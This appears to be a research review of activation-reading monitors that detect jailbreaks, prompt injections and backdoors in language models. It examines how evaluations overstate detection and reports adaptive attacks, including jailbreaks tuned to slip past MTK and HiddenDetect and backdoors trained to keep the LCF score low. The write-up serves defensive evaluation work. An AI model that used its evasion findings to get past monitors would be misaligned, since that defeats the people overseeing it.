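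In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. Mechanistic anomaly detection would ideally rely on a full explanation of how networks work, but the team has moved away from that long-term aim and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months.

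## What besides manipulation raises the score?

Most tests of detectors compare a few collections of attacks with a few collections of harmless prompts, whereas a monitor in production receives prompts from many sources. The two groups in a test usually differ in intent, but also in length, format, topic and difficulty, and a detector that picks up any of these other differences can score well without detecting manipulation. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in probes, which learn from labelled examples and mostly read one layer, so the results apply only indirectly to layerwise scores. But both kinds of detector are tested on many of the same collections, so layerwise scores could look misleadingly good for the same reasons.

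### Testing on an unseen dataset

The usual test, cross-validation, pools all the datasets and splits the pool at random into several parts. For each part, it trains a probe on the others and tests it on that part, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. Suppose every email in the pool is harmless and every role-play prompt is an attack. A probe that had learned only to tell emails from role-play would get a perfect score, but it would miss injections in emails.

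Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones. In those eleven, recognising the dataset is enough to get the label right. The probes read the hidden state of the last token of the user's message. Fomin tested them first by ordinary cross-validation, then by leaving out one whole dataset at a time and testing on it:

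| Model | AUROC, ordinary cross-validation | AUROC, whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports differences of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, though the published figures for the smallest model give nearly 17. On that model, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rises from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 6.

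A dataset's official test split does not solve the problem, because its prompts come from the same source as the training prompts. For one collection of jailbreaks and harmless prompts, the Llama probe was 94.5% accurate on the official split but 69.1% accurate when Fomin left the whole collection out of training.

Results also varied widely between datasets, which the average hides. On Llama, the probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench, with each held out in turn. It caught 98.9% of the tool-result injections in the InjecAgent benchmark, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them. The Llama probe falsely flagged 0.4% of the harmless instructions in the Dolly collection and 17.4% of the emails from the Enron company archive. Someone installing such a probe would have little idea how well it would work on their own traffic.

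The test may exaggerate the drop in AUROC because each held-out dataset has its own probe, and the overall AUROC ranks the scores from all the probes together. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the overall AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own prompts well. The drops in accuracy don't have this problem, and they matter more for a monitor, which has to apply a fixed threshold to every input.

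Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's source dataset from the same hidden states, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset before training the probe lowered average accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. With the dataset directions removed, detection rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that help to detect attacks, so removing the former also removes information useful for detection. Six other attempted remedies also failed to close the gap.

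Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts identified in the study cause the gap. Removing 14 suspect features from one version of the probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information.

### Harmless requests in a harmful form

Probes trained on narrower data can fail almost completely on prompts from other collections. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one collection of harmful questions and one of harmless instructions. The probes' accuracy was close to 99% or higher on new prompts from the same two collections, but they caught only 0% to 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training data, they flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones.

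A probable explanation for the failure is that the harmful training examples were mostly questions and the harmless ones mostly commands. HarmBench and AdvBench consist largely of commands, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would fail on them.

Wang and colleagues tested the influence of form more directly by having GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o then reworded the sentences without changing their meaning, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Individual words also mattered, since the probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which include questions such as how to kill a Python process.

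A classifier with no access to any model did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from familiar collections by counting single words or short word sequences. Its accuracies ranged from 84% to 100% and were mostly above 95%. A high score on such a test therefore does not show that hidden states contributed anything beyond vocabulary.

The choice of layer made some difference but did not solve the problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, separate probes for the first, middle and last layers, trained on the same pair of collections, caught 23.3%, 31.7% and 41.7% of AdvBench's requests, respectively. These results suggest that the misleading cues are present throughout the network, but the experiment did not test whether combining layers would generalize better.

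When asked to classify prompts as harmful or harmless, three of the models themselves were at least 96.5% accurate on every collection. The probes therefore failed because of what they learned from their training data, which came from only two collections with at most about 500 prompts each. Broader or better-matched training can help. For instance, the exposure probe that Dong and colleagues trained on AgentDojo still worked well on two other benchmarks.

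### Scrambled text in the same banner

A matched control keeps everything about an attack except the property that the detector should respond to. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, built such controls for an agent that operates websites by looking at screenshots. They replayed recorded browsing tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B and placed an injection in one step of each task. Some injections were banners drawn on the screenshot, and others were text hidden in the page's underlying structure or in a tool's output.

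The probe read hidden states from six depths in the network, and it separated steps with a malicious banner from clean steps with an AUROC of 0.998. The researchers then drew three kinds of harmless banner in the same place, on the same screenshots and in the same colour, and scored them with the same probe:

| Harmless banner | AUROC, harmless banner against clean steps | AUROC, malicious banner against harmless banner |
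|---|---|---|
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe reacted to scrambled text as strongly as to the attack. It evidently detects the appearance of a banner with writing on it, and the meaning of the writing has at most a modest influence. The 0.718 for harmless instructions is consistent with some sensitivity to meaning, but it comes from only five different instructions. The whole test used only 20 browsing tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the scrambled banner runs from 0.327 to 0.647. The scrambled text also kept the attack's mixture of characters and punctuation, so the probe may be responding to the typography of the attacks rather than to writing in general.

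For the text injections, the probe's AUROC was only 0.705 in page structure and 0.771 in tool output. Four facts about each step separated attacks from clean steps perfectly: its position in the task, the number of steps in the task, the length of the prompt, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version. The length difference is zero for every clean step and positive for every injected one, so the perfect score follows from how the test pairs its prompts. A detector could therefore pass this test without any information about the content of the added text. The result does not mean that length would catch attacks in real traffic, where a monitor has no clean version to compare with.

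In a more informative comparison, Li and colleagues inserted harmless text roughly as long as the attack in the same places, and compared the probe's scores on both versions. AUROC was 0.355 for page structure and 0.362 for tool output, so the harmless text usually scored higher than the attack.

This probe had access to several layers and still failed the controls. Reading more of the network gives a detector more evidence but doesn't show which differences between the two groups matter.

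### Have layerwise scores passed these tests?

No layerwise score covered so far has passed all three kinds of test, though several have passed part of one. The tests use a held-out dataset, harmless prompts worded like attacks, and harmless text inserted where the attack would be.

Length alone does not account for every result. Saghir's distance score still detected spam to some extent after the inputs were matched for length, and scores from Min and colleagues' LCF did not rise with the length of an injection. But LCF has not been tested on the comparison with harmless text that the browsing probe failed. In the examples Min and colleagues print, the injected text also appears to follow an all-caps label announcing an instruction to the assistant. If the prompts themselves contained this label, LCF could have reacted to the label alone.

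The entropy trends failed outright on harmless prompts with alarming wording. MTK did well on such prompts, but only on those from a collection that was also in its reference bank. The main test by Zhang and colleagues includes ordinary prompts from ToxicChat, which is not in the bank, so it partly tests whether MTK accepts an unfamiliar kind of harmless prompt.

Sim and Park ran the experiment closest to Fomin's test. They left out each of their three hardest collections in turn, and the AUROC of their layerwise features fell from 0.955 to 0.821. Part of the drop must come from how hard those collections are, but the comparison gives no reason to think that layerwise features are unaffected by a change of dataset.

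An independent test of MTK also found much lower detection rates than its designers reported. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) replayed sequences of jailbreaks against Llama 2 in which the attacker switches partway through to a method the defender has not seen. MTK blocked 39.7% of the attacks in these sequences that had originally succeeded. In sequences made up entirely of known methods, it flagged 62.2% of all attack prompts, including those that had failed. In the designers' test on the same model, MTK caught 93% of GCG attacks at a 5% false positive rate.

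These figures are not directly comparable, because the attacks differ and the replay counts only successful ones. MTK never trains on jailbreaks, so every attack method is new to it, and the switch in methods cannot by itself explain the low rate. The result is consistent with Gupta and Tembey's finding that some injection detectors caught failed attacks more easily than successful ones.

Topic can clearly raise a layerwise score, since LCF flagged many harmful requests that contained no manipulation. The effect of question difficulty is less clear, because LCF's test on TruthfulQA used equally hard questions for calibration.

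### When ordinary inputs look strange

Detectors such as LCF learn only from ordinary prompts, so they avoid one problem that Fomin describes, which is learning to classify prompts as malicious because they are formatted like those in an attack collection. However, they score anything unlike the calibration set as suspicious, including a new language, subject or file type.

This quickly becomes a practical problem. LCF needed separate calibrations for emails and programming questions, which are among the most common things people give a language model.

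As a simplified example of why the mismatch matters, suppose one coordinate of a layer's step measures how much code a prompt contains. It is near 0 for general instructions and near 1 for programming questions, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. After calibration on general instructions, a harmless programming question is about 10 standard deviations from normal, so it looks more anomalous than an attack that shifts some other coordinate by 3 standard deviations.

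Calibrating on an equal mixture of the two groups removes the false alarm, but it can also hide an attack that narrower calibration would catch. The average is now 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.51, so the programming question is less than one standard deviation away. But if an email with a malicious snippet of code puts the coordinate at 0.5, it is exactly at the new average and adds nothing to the score. With calibration on general instructions alone, the same email would have been 5 standard deviations from the average.

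Separate calibrations and nearest-neighbour scores can both help with mixed traffic, but they require knowing in advance what kinds of traffic will arrive. With separate calibrations, the system must also choose which one applies to each prompt, and an attacker who can make an email look like a programming question may be able to influence that choice.

A detector that measures distance can still depend on the dataset, even when it has examples of attacks. Fomin also tried a classifier that uses Mahalanobis distance to assign each prompt to the nearer of two averages, one for malicious prompts and one for harmless ones. On held-out datasets it was 76.0% accurate, compared with 81.8% for the probe. Its false alarm rate on the Enron emails was about 10 points lower than the probe's. But on BIPIA, where nearly all the prompts contain an injection, it was right only 32.0% of the time, compared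 with 63.1% for the probe.

### How many alarms are real?

Even a detector that responded only to manipulation would raise many false alarms if manipulation were rare. If a share $\pi$ of prompts is hostile, the true positive rate is $T$ and the false positive rate is $F$, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

In the earlier example, one prompt in a thousand is hostile, and the detector catches 95% of hostile prompts but wrongly flags 5% of the others. A million prompts would then produce 950 true alarms and 49,950 false ones, so fewer than 2% of alarms would be real. If the false positive rate were 0.1%, there would be 999 false alarms, and about half of all alarms would be real.

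That second result assumes that the detector still catches 95% of attacks at the stricter threshold. MTK does not. Its published detection rates for GCG attacks would give these results if every attack in the million prompts were of that kind:

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 5% false positives | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false positives | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
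| MTK at 5% false positives | 930 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| MTK at 1% false positives | 740 | 9,990 | 6.9% |
| MTK at 0.1% false positives | 190 | 999 | 16.0% |

With the strictest threshold, MTK misses four in five attacks, and most of its alarms are still false. Its AUROC of 0.93 for the same attack and model does not reveal these errors.

Tests with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, as in the evaluation of MTK, make false alarms easy to overlook. If a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts, 95% of its alarms in such a test are real. The share of attacks varies between services, and if one prompt in ten were an attack, about 68% of the alarms would be real.

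The false positive rate in use may differ from the rate measured in testing, although the formula assumes they are the same. In the held-out tests, Fomin's probe on Llama flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts overall, but the rate ranged from 0.4% to 17.4% across collections. A service whose users mostly sent emails like Enron's would get false alarms at more than twice the overall rate.

### What to do with a flagged input

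At these error rates, a detector is better suited to the first stage of a system like Anthropic's, which sends flagged inputs to a slower check, than to blocking inputs on its own. With 95% detection and 5% false positives, the slower check would have to examine only 50,900 of the million prompts, which reduces its workload by about 95%. The detector would fail to flag 50 attacks, however, and the system would miss them. If the slower check recognises 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly rejects 1% of the harmless prompts, the two stages together stop 855 attacks and block about 500 harmless prompts, so 63% of the blocked prompts are attacks.

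This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, which is optimistic because both may flag the same harmless question about poisons. The second stage is most useful if it relies on different evidence, such as the meaning of the text if the first stage measured hidden states. Anthropic's probe and its separate classifier worked better together for a similar reason.

A provider can also look for repeated alarms from the same account. If each harmless prompt has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, the chance of three or more alarms in ten prompts is about 1.2%. But false alarms caused by unfamiliar inputs are not independent. Someone who writes in a language missing from the calibration set might trigger the alarm every time, and would look more suspicious than an attacker who mixes attacks with ordinary questions.

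Qian and colleagues tested a version of this idea with hidden states. For each known attack method, their monitor measures how unusual a prompt would be if it came from that method, and averages this measure over the last ten prompts. If the recent prompts fit even the best-matching method poorly for three steps in a row, the monitor sends every later prompt in the sequence to a stricter review. The monitor therefore responds to sustained changes and is little affected by a single odd prompt.

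Adding the monitor to MTK raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1%. It sent another 8.0% of prompts to review, and every 100 extra reviews stopped about seven more successful attacks. A variant that accumulates evidence over the whole sequence reached 49.7% with 10.9% more reviews. These figures assume that review always prevents the harmful reply. The sequences consisted entirely of attack prompts, so the effect on ordinary users, who would make up nearly all of a real service's traffic, is still unknown.

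## Does the signal survive an attacker who knows of the monitor?

Almost none of the detection rates so far come from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the detector in order to evade it. Such attacks are realistic because researchers publish how their detectors work, often with code, and anyone can download the open models they tested. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) notes that researchers have managed to evade several kinds of hidden-state monitors, including out-of-distribution detectors.

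### What a robust detector would imply

Researchers have studied this problem for longer in image classifiers, where an attacker can often cause a wrong label by changing the pixels very slightly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, if we ignore computing time, detecting such altered images is almost as hard as labelling them correctly, even though a detector only has to reject them.

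Consider a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels the original image $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$:

1. Run the detector on the altered image $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image, return its label.
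2. If it rejects the image, search all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

If $\hat x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of the original, the search always succeeds, because the original is in range and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$ instead, but that image cannot be far from the original:

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon.$$

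The detector is robust at that distance, so the label it gives $x'$ is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect up to eight errors can correct up to four.

The search would take far too long in practice. But the classifier needs no more training data than the detector did, and Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. We should therefore be as surprised by a strong claim about detection as by the matching claim about classification.

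Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. If its published error rates are right, it handles at least 81% of images correctly when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. That would imply a classifier that is 81% accurate against changes of up to 10, but the best real classifier was 59% accurate against such changes.

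Most of the 14 teams had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors completely. By contrast, results for methods with mathematically guaranteed accuracy match the theorem's prediction almost exactly. The best guaranteed accuracy was 37% for a detector against changes of up to 8, and 39% for a classifier against changes of up to 4 on the same scale.

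### From images to prompts

The theorem holds for any true distance, including the number of words that differ between two prompts. But it assumes that the correct label stays the same within a given distance of the input. Slightly changing a photo's brightness does not turn a cat into a dog, but changing one word of a prompt can make a harmful request harmless. Jailbreaks can also make large changes, such as surrounding a request with pages of other text.

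A jailbreak preserves the intent of the request, and there is no agreed way to measure distance in intent. Even a plausible measure might not satisfy the triangle inequality, the first step in the formula above. Tramèr gives an example from images, where the proof fails for attacks that alter one patch of a picture because the size of the patch is not a true distance.

The theorem therefore has little direct bearing on prompts, but we can make a similar check without it. Suppose a model refuses every plainly harmful request, and a monitor flags every disguised one and accepts harmless prompts. Together they would recognise harmful requests in any wording, which developers have not managed to train models to do reliably. If a simple statistic on hidden states appears to achieve this, it is more likely that the test was weak than that the statistic works.

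Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that for some language models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. They constructed these models for the proof, and the result covers only filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals. The model has time to work out the harmful content, but such a filter does not.

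Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. Their proof does not cover a monitor that reads hidden states, because such a monitor uses the model's own calculations. The proof gives a reason to look inside the model, but it does not show that internal monitors succeed.

### Jailbreaks adapted to the detector

Zhang and colleagues tested their detector, MTK, and four others on jailbreaks adapted to each one. MTK ranks a prompt's nearest known examples at every layer. The others use fixed features of the model's internal state. HiddenDetect uses a refusal direction, SaP a learned region of safe hidden states, HSF a small classifier on the last layer, and GradSafe the model's gradients. The researchers set all the thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on ordinary instructions. The first column of results, for comparison, comes from their test with ordinary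 GCG attacks:

| Detector | Ordinary attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adapted attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adapted attacks caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The adapted attacks still jailbroke Llama 2 in 57% to 81% of cases and Vicuna in 81% to 92%. Attackers who knew about the detector could therefore evade the four fixed-feature methods almost completely without making their attacks useless.

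Other defenders have seen similar failures in probes that read one layer. Wen and colleagues adapted prompt injections to evade their own detector, which reads layer 24 and had caught every ordinary injection at a 5% false positive rate. It caught 48% of the adapted ones, and the model still complied with them. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, a defence paper from June 2026, reports that a probe that checks the start of the model's reply caught 65% of the variants designed to avoid it on a Llama model and none on a Mistral model.

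The same paper shows that a high detection rate under attack can be misleading without the false positive rate on harmless replies in the same format. The Llama probe stopped every attempt at one kind of adapted attack, but it also stopped every harmless reply in that format.

### How strong is the result for MTK?

MTK did far better than its rivals, but its figures are less reliable than they look. Zhang and colleagues report that only 17% of the adapted attacks on Llama 2 and 13% of those on Vicuna succeeded and escaped detection. They calculated these figures by multiplying the share of attacks that succeeded by the share that MTK missed, rather than counting the cases directly. That is accurate only if an attack's success is unrelated to whether MTK detects it.

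On Llama 2, 72% of the attacks succeeded and MTK missed 24%, so the share that both succeeded and went undetected could be anywhere from zero to 24%. On Vicuna, 88% succeeded and MTK missed 15%, so that share could be anywhere from 3% to 15%. If MTK, like some injection detectors, catches failed attacks more easily than successful ones, the true shares are higher than the published ones.

The researchers also tried 27 versions of the attack on Llama 2, using three designs at nine settings each. MTK caught 85% of attacks on average, and the published estimate is that at most 19% of the attacks in any version both succeeded and escaped detection. MTK caught only 29% of attacks in the version it detected least often, but just 21% of the attacks in that version still worked as jailbreaks. This supports the idea that an attacker has to accept a lower success rate to avoid detection.

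For one of the three attack designs, the detection rate rose from 75% to 100% as its settings put more emphasis on avoiding detection, and the attack's success rate fell to almost zero. A working attack should have become harder to detect, so these results probably reflect a failed attack rather than a strong detector. They also raise the average detection rate, which is 80% without that design.

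The samples may also have been small. For the design behind the 76% figure, all nine detection rates match whole numbers out of 21 after rounding, as expected if each rate came from about 21 attacks, although the described test set has 500. If the 76% figure came from 16 detections in 21 attacks, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 55% to 89%.

The threshold is a larger concern. In *Beyond AUROC* (November 2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues reran MTK on non-adaptive attacks and on messages from real chatbot users. They set the threshold to give 5% false positives on Dolly, the instruction collection that Zhang and colleagues used in the adaptive test. At that threshold, MTK flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless messages on Llama 2 and 25.2% on Vicuna. To keep false alarms at 5%, a service would need a threshold that flags fewer messages, which would also catch fewer of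 the adapted attacks.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that MTK withstands attacks partly because its ranks change in jumps, so an attacker cannot optimise against them directly and has to use an approximation. This makes an attack harder, but many harmful prompts could still pass the monitor, and an attacker with a better approximation might find them. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may disprove their assumption that jailbreaks always follow a distinctive path.

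### Backdoors adapted to the detector

Someone who plants a backdoor has more control than someone who writes a prompt, because training can change the hidden states. Min and colleagues tested LCF, their score for unusual steps between layers, on backdoors trained to keep that score low. Each of their three triggers made Llama-3 8B insult the user. The table shows the share of attacks that escaped detection at three levels of training pressure to keep LCF low. No attacks escaped detection without this pressure.

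| Trigger | All layers, pressure 1 | All layers, pressure 2 | All layers, pressure 5 | One layer, pressure 1 | One layer, pressure 2 | One layer, pressure 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 0% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 27.5% | 97% | 90% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 98.5% | 97% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 0% | 0% | 76.5% | 0% | 35% | 100% |

At the lowest pressure, LCF stopped every attack. At the highest, it still stopped most attacks for two of the three triggers but missed three in four for the third. The single-layer version did much worse, which is the most direct evidence that using all the layers makes evasion harder. However, Min and colleagues tested both versions on the same backdoors, which they had adapted to the all-layer score rather than the single-layer one.

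Min and colleagues suggest that attackers can evade the monitor only up to a point, because more pressure to look normal would stop the backdoor from working. Results for two of the triggers do level off, but those for the third don't. Even at the highest pressure, 90% to 100% of attacks succeeded against the single-layer version, so the backdoors were evidently still working well. With only three levels of pressure, one model and one behaviour, we can't tell how typical either pattern is.

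The test also does not show how well LCF would detect adapted jailbreaks or prompt injections, which Min and colleagues leave to future work. It might detect them better than it did backdoors, since an attacker who controls only the input text has less control over the hidden states. But on Llama-3, LCF missed more than half of the malicious code injected into programming questions, even though those injections were not adapted to evade it.

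### Is it harder to look normal at every layer?

The case for monitoring every layer is that an attacker must make the hidden states look normal at all depths and still get the behaviour they want. A successful attack's hidden states must differ somewhere from those of any harmless prompt, because if they matched exactly, the model would respond as it does to that prompt.

Real monitors don't check for exact matches, however. In Llama-3 8B, LCF reduces a trajectory across 32 layers from about 131,000 numbers to one, so many different trajectories have the same score. The attacker needs only one that stays below the threshold and produces the harmful reply, so the hidden states don't have to look normal at every layer.

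Suppose a monitor adds up the squared z-scores of 32 uncorrelated layers and flags the highest 10% of ordinary prompts. If the z-scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold is a total of about 42.6. A prompt with typical scores at 31 layers has a total of about 31 from those layers, so the remaining layer can reach a z-score of about 3.4 before the prompt is flagged. A monitor that used only that layer, with the same false positive rate, would flag the prompt at about 1.6. Pooling many layers allows a larger deviation at any one of them, which may be why LCF missed some ordinary backdoors that its single-layer version caught.

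Layers are also far from independent, because they share a running sum. If the scores of 32 layers all had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, averaging them would reduce random variation only as much as averaging 1.2 independent scores. An attack that makes one layer look normal will often do the same for its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues found that MTK worked nearly as well with only the deeper half of the layers, which suggests much of the information is repeated across layers.

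Correlation between layers can also help the defender. To evade LCF, an attacker has to keep each layer's deviation small and also preserve the usual agreement between layers. A detector that averaged the layers would not impose the second requirement.

The number of layers alone does not explain which detectors held up in the tests. Zhang and colleagues attribute HiddenDetect's failure to its use of a single layer, but they also describe it as adding up scores from a set of layers. According to Tehabsim and colleagues, the version in that comparison covered layers 16 to 29. It still caught at most 4% of the adapted attacks. MTK uses more layers, but it also differs in other ways, including its use of ranks and its bank of examples, which could account for some of its better results.

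### A conflict between two aims

JBShield is a detector that checks for a "toxic" and a "jailbreak" concept, each at one layer. Its designers reported that no adapted attacks succeeded in some settings, but Derya and Sunar's attack on Llama-3 8B succeeded 46.2% of the time on average and 53.4% in its strongest version. Recalibrating JBShield with more examples did not stop the attack.

These attacks left an inconsistent pattern across layers, so Derya and Sunar built a detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), to look for it. RTV measures how closely the hidden states align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers per prompt. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance of those numbers from normal patterns. RTV had an AUROC of 0.99 on the attacks that had defeated JBShield. When Derya and Sunar attacked RTV with full knowledge of how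 it works, their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

They propose that this is because an attacker has two conflicting aims, to suppress the model's tendency to refuse and to keep the refusal pattern of a harmless prompt. They do not attribute it to the number of measurements, since RTV uses only 15 and Mahalanobis detectors that use thousands of raw coordinates have been evaded.

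An attacker's two aims, avoiding a refusal and keeping a normal refusal pattern, may conflict, but they don't have to. Every harmless prompt that the model answers achieves both, so the aims conflict only if harmful content makes a normal pattern hard to achieve. Derya and Sunar treat this as an empirical question, and their 7% figure is encouraging, though it covers only one family of attacks.

### When designers attack their own detector

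MTK, LCF and RTV were all tested by their own designers. A failed attack does not show that a network is robust, because weak attacks often miss adversarial inputs that exist. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) report in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that only a handful of the hundreds of defences proposed for image classifiers held up.

Tramèr describes a detector for handwritten digits whose low miss rate mostly reflected a weak attack. Its designers reported that it missed at most 5% of attacks adapted to it, at a false positive rate of up to 20%. But their test allowed the attacker to change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit, so a competent attacker could have turned one digit into another.

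*TrajGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that follows hidden states as the model writes its reply. It reports a 95% detection rate but leaves defending against attackers with full knowledge of the system as an open problem.

A defender can update a detector to catch a new attack, but the update may make it worse at catching others. Tehabsim and colleagues changed the examples in a detector's reference data and found that better coverage of one family of attacks could reduce coverage of others. Defenders therefore have to test each update on the old attacks as well as the new one.

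Adding a detector that relies on different evidence may help more than monitoring another layer. When Wen and colleagues adapted injections to evade their layer-24 probe, a separate text classifier's detection rate fell only from 62.5% to 60%. If the two detectors made independent errors, about 21% of the injections would get past both. But these injections targeted only the probe, and an attacker who knew about the text classifier could try to evade it too. Wen and colleagues recommend their probe as a complementary signal, not as a defence on its own.
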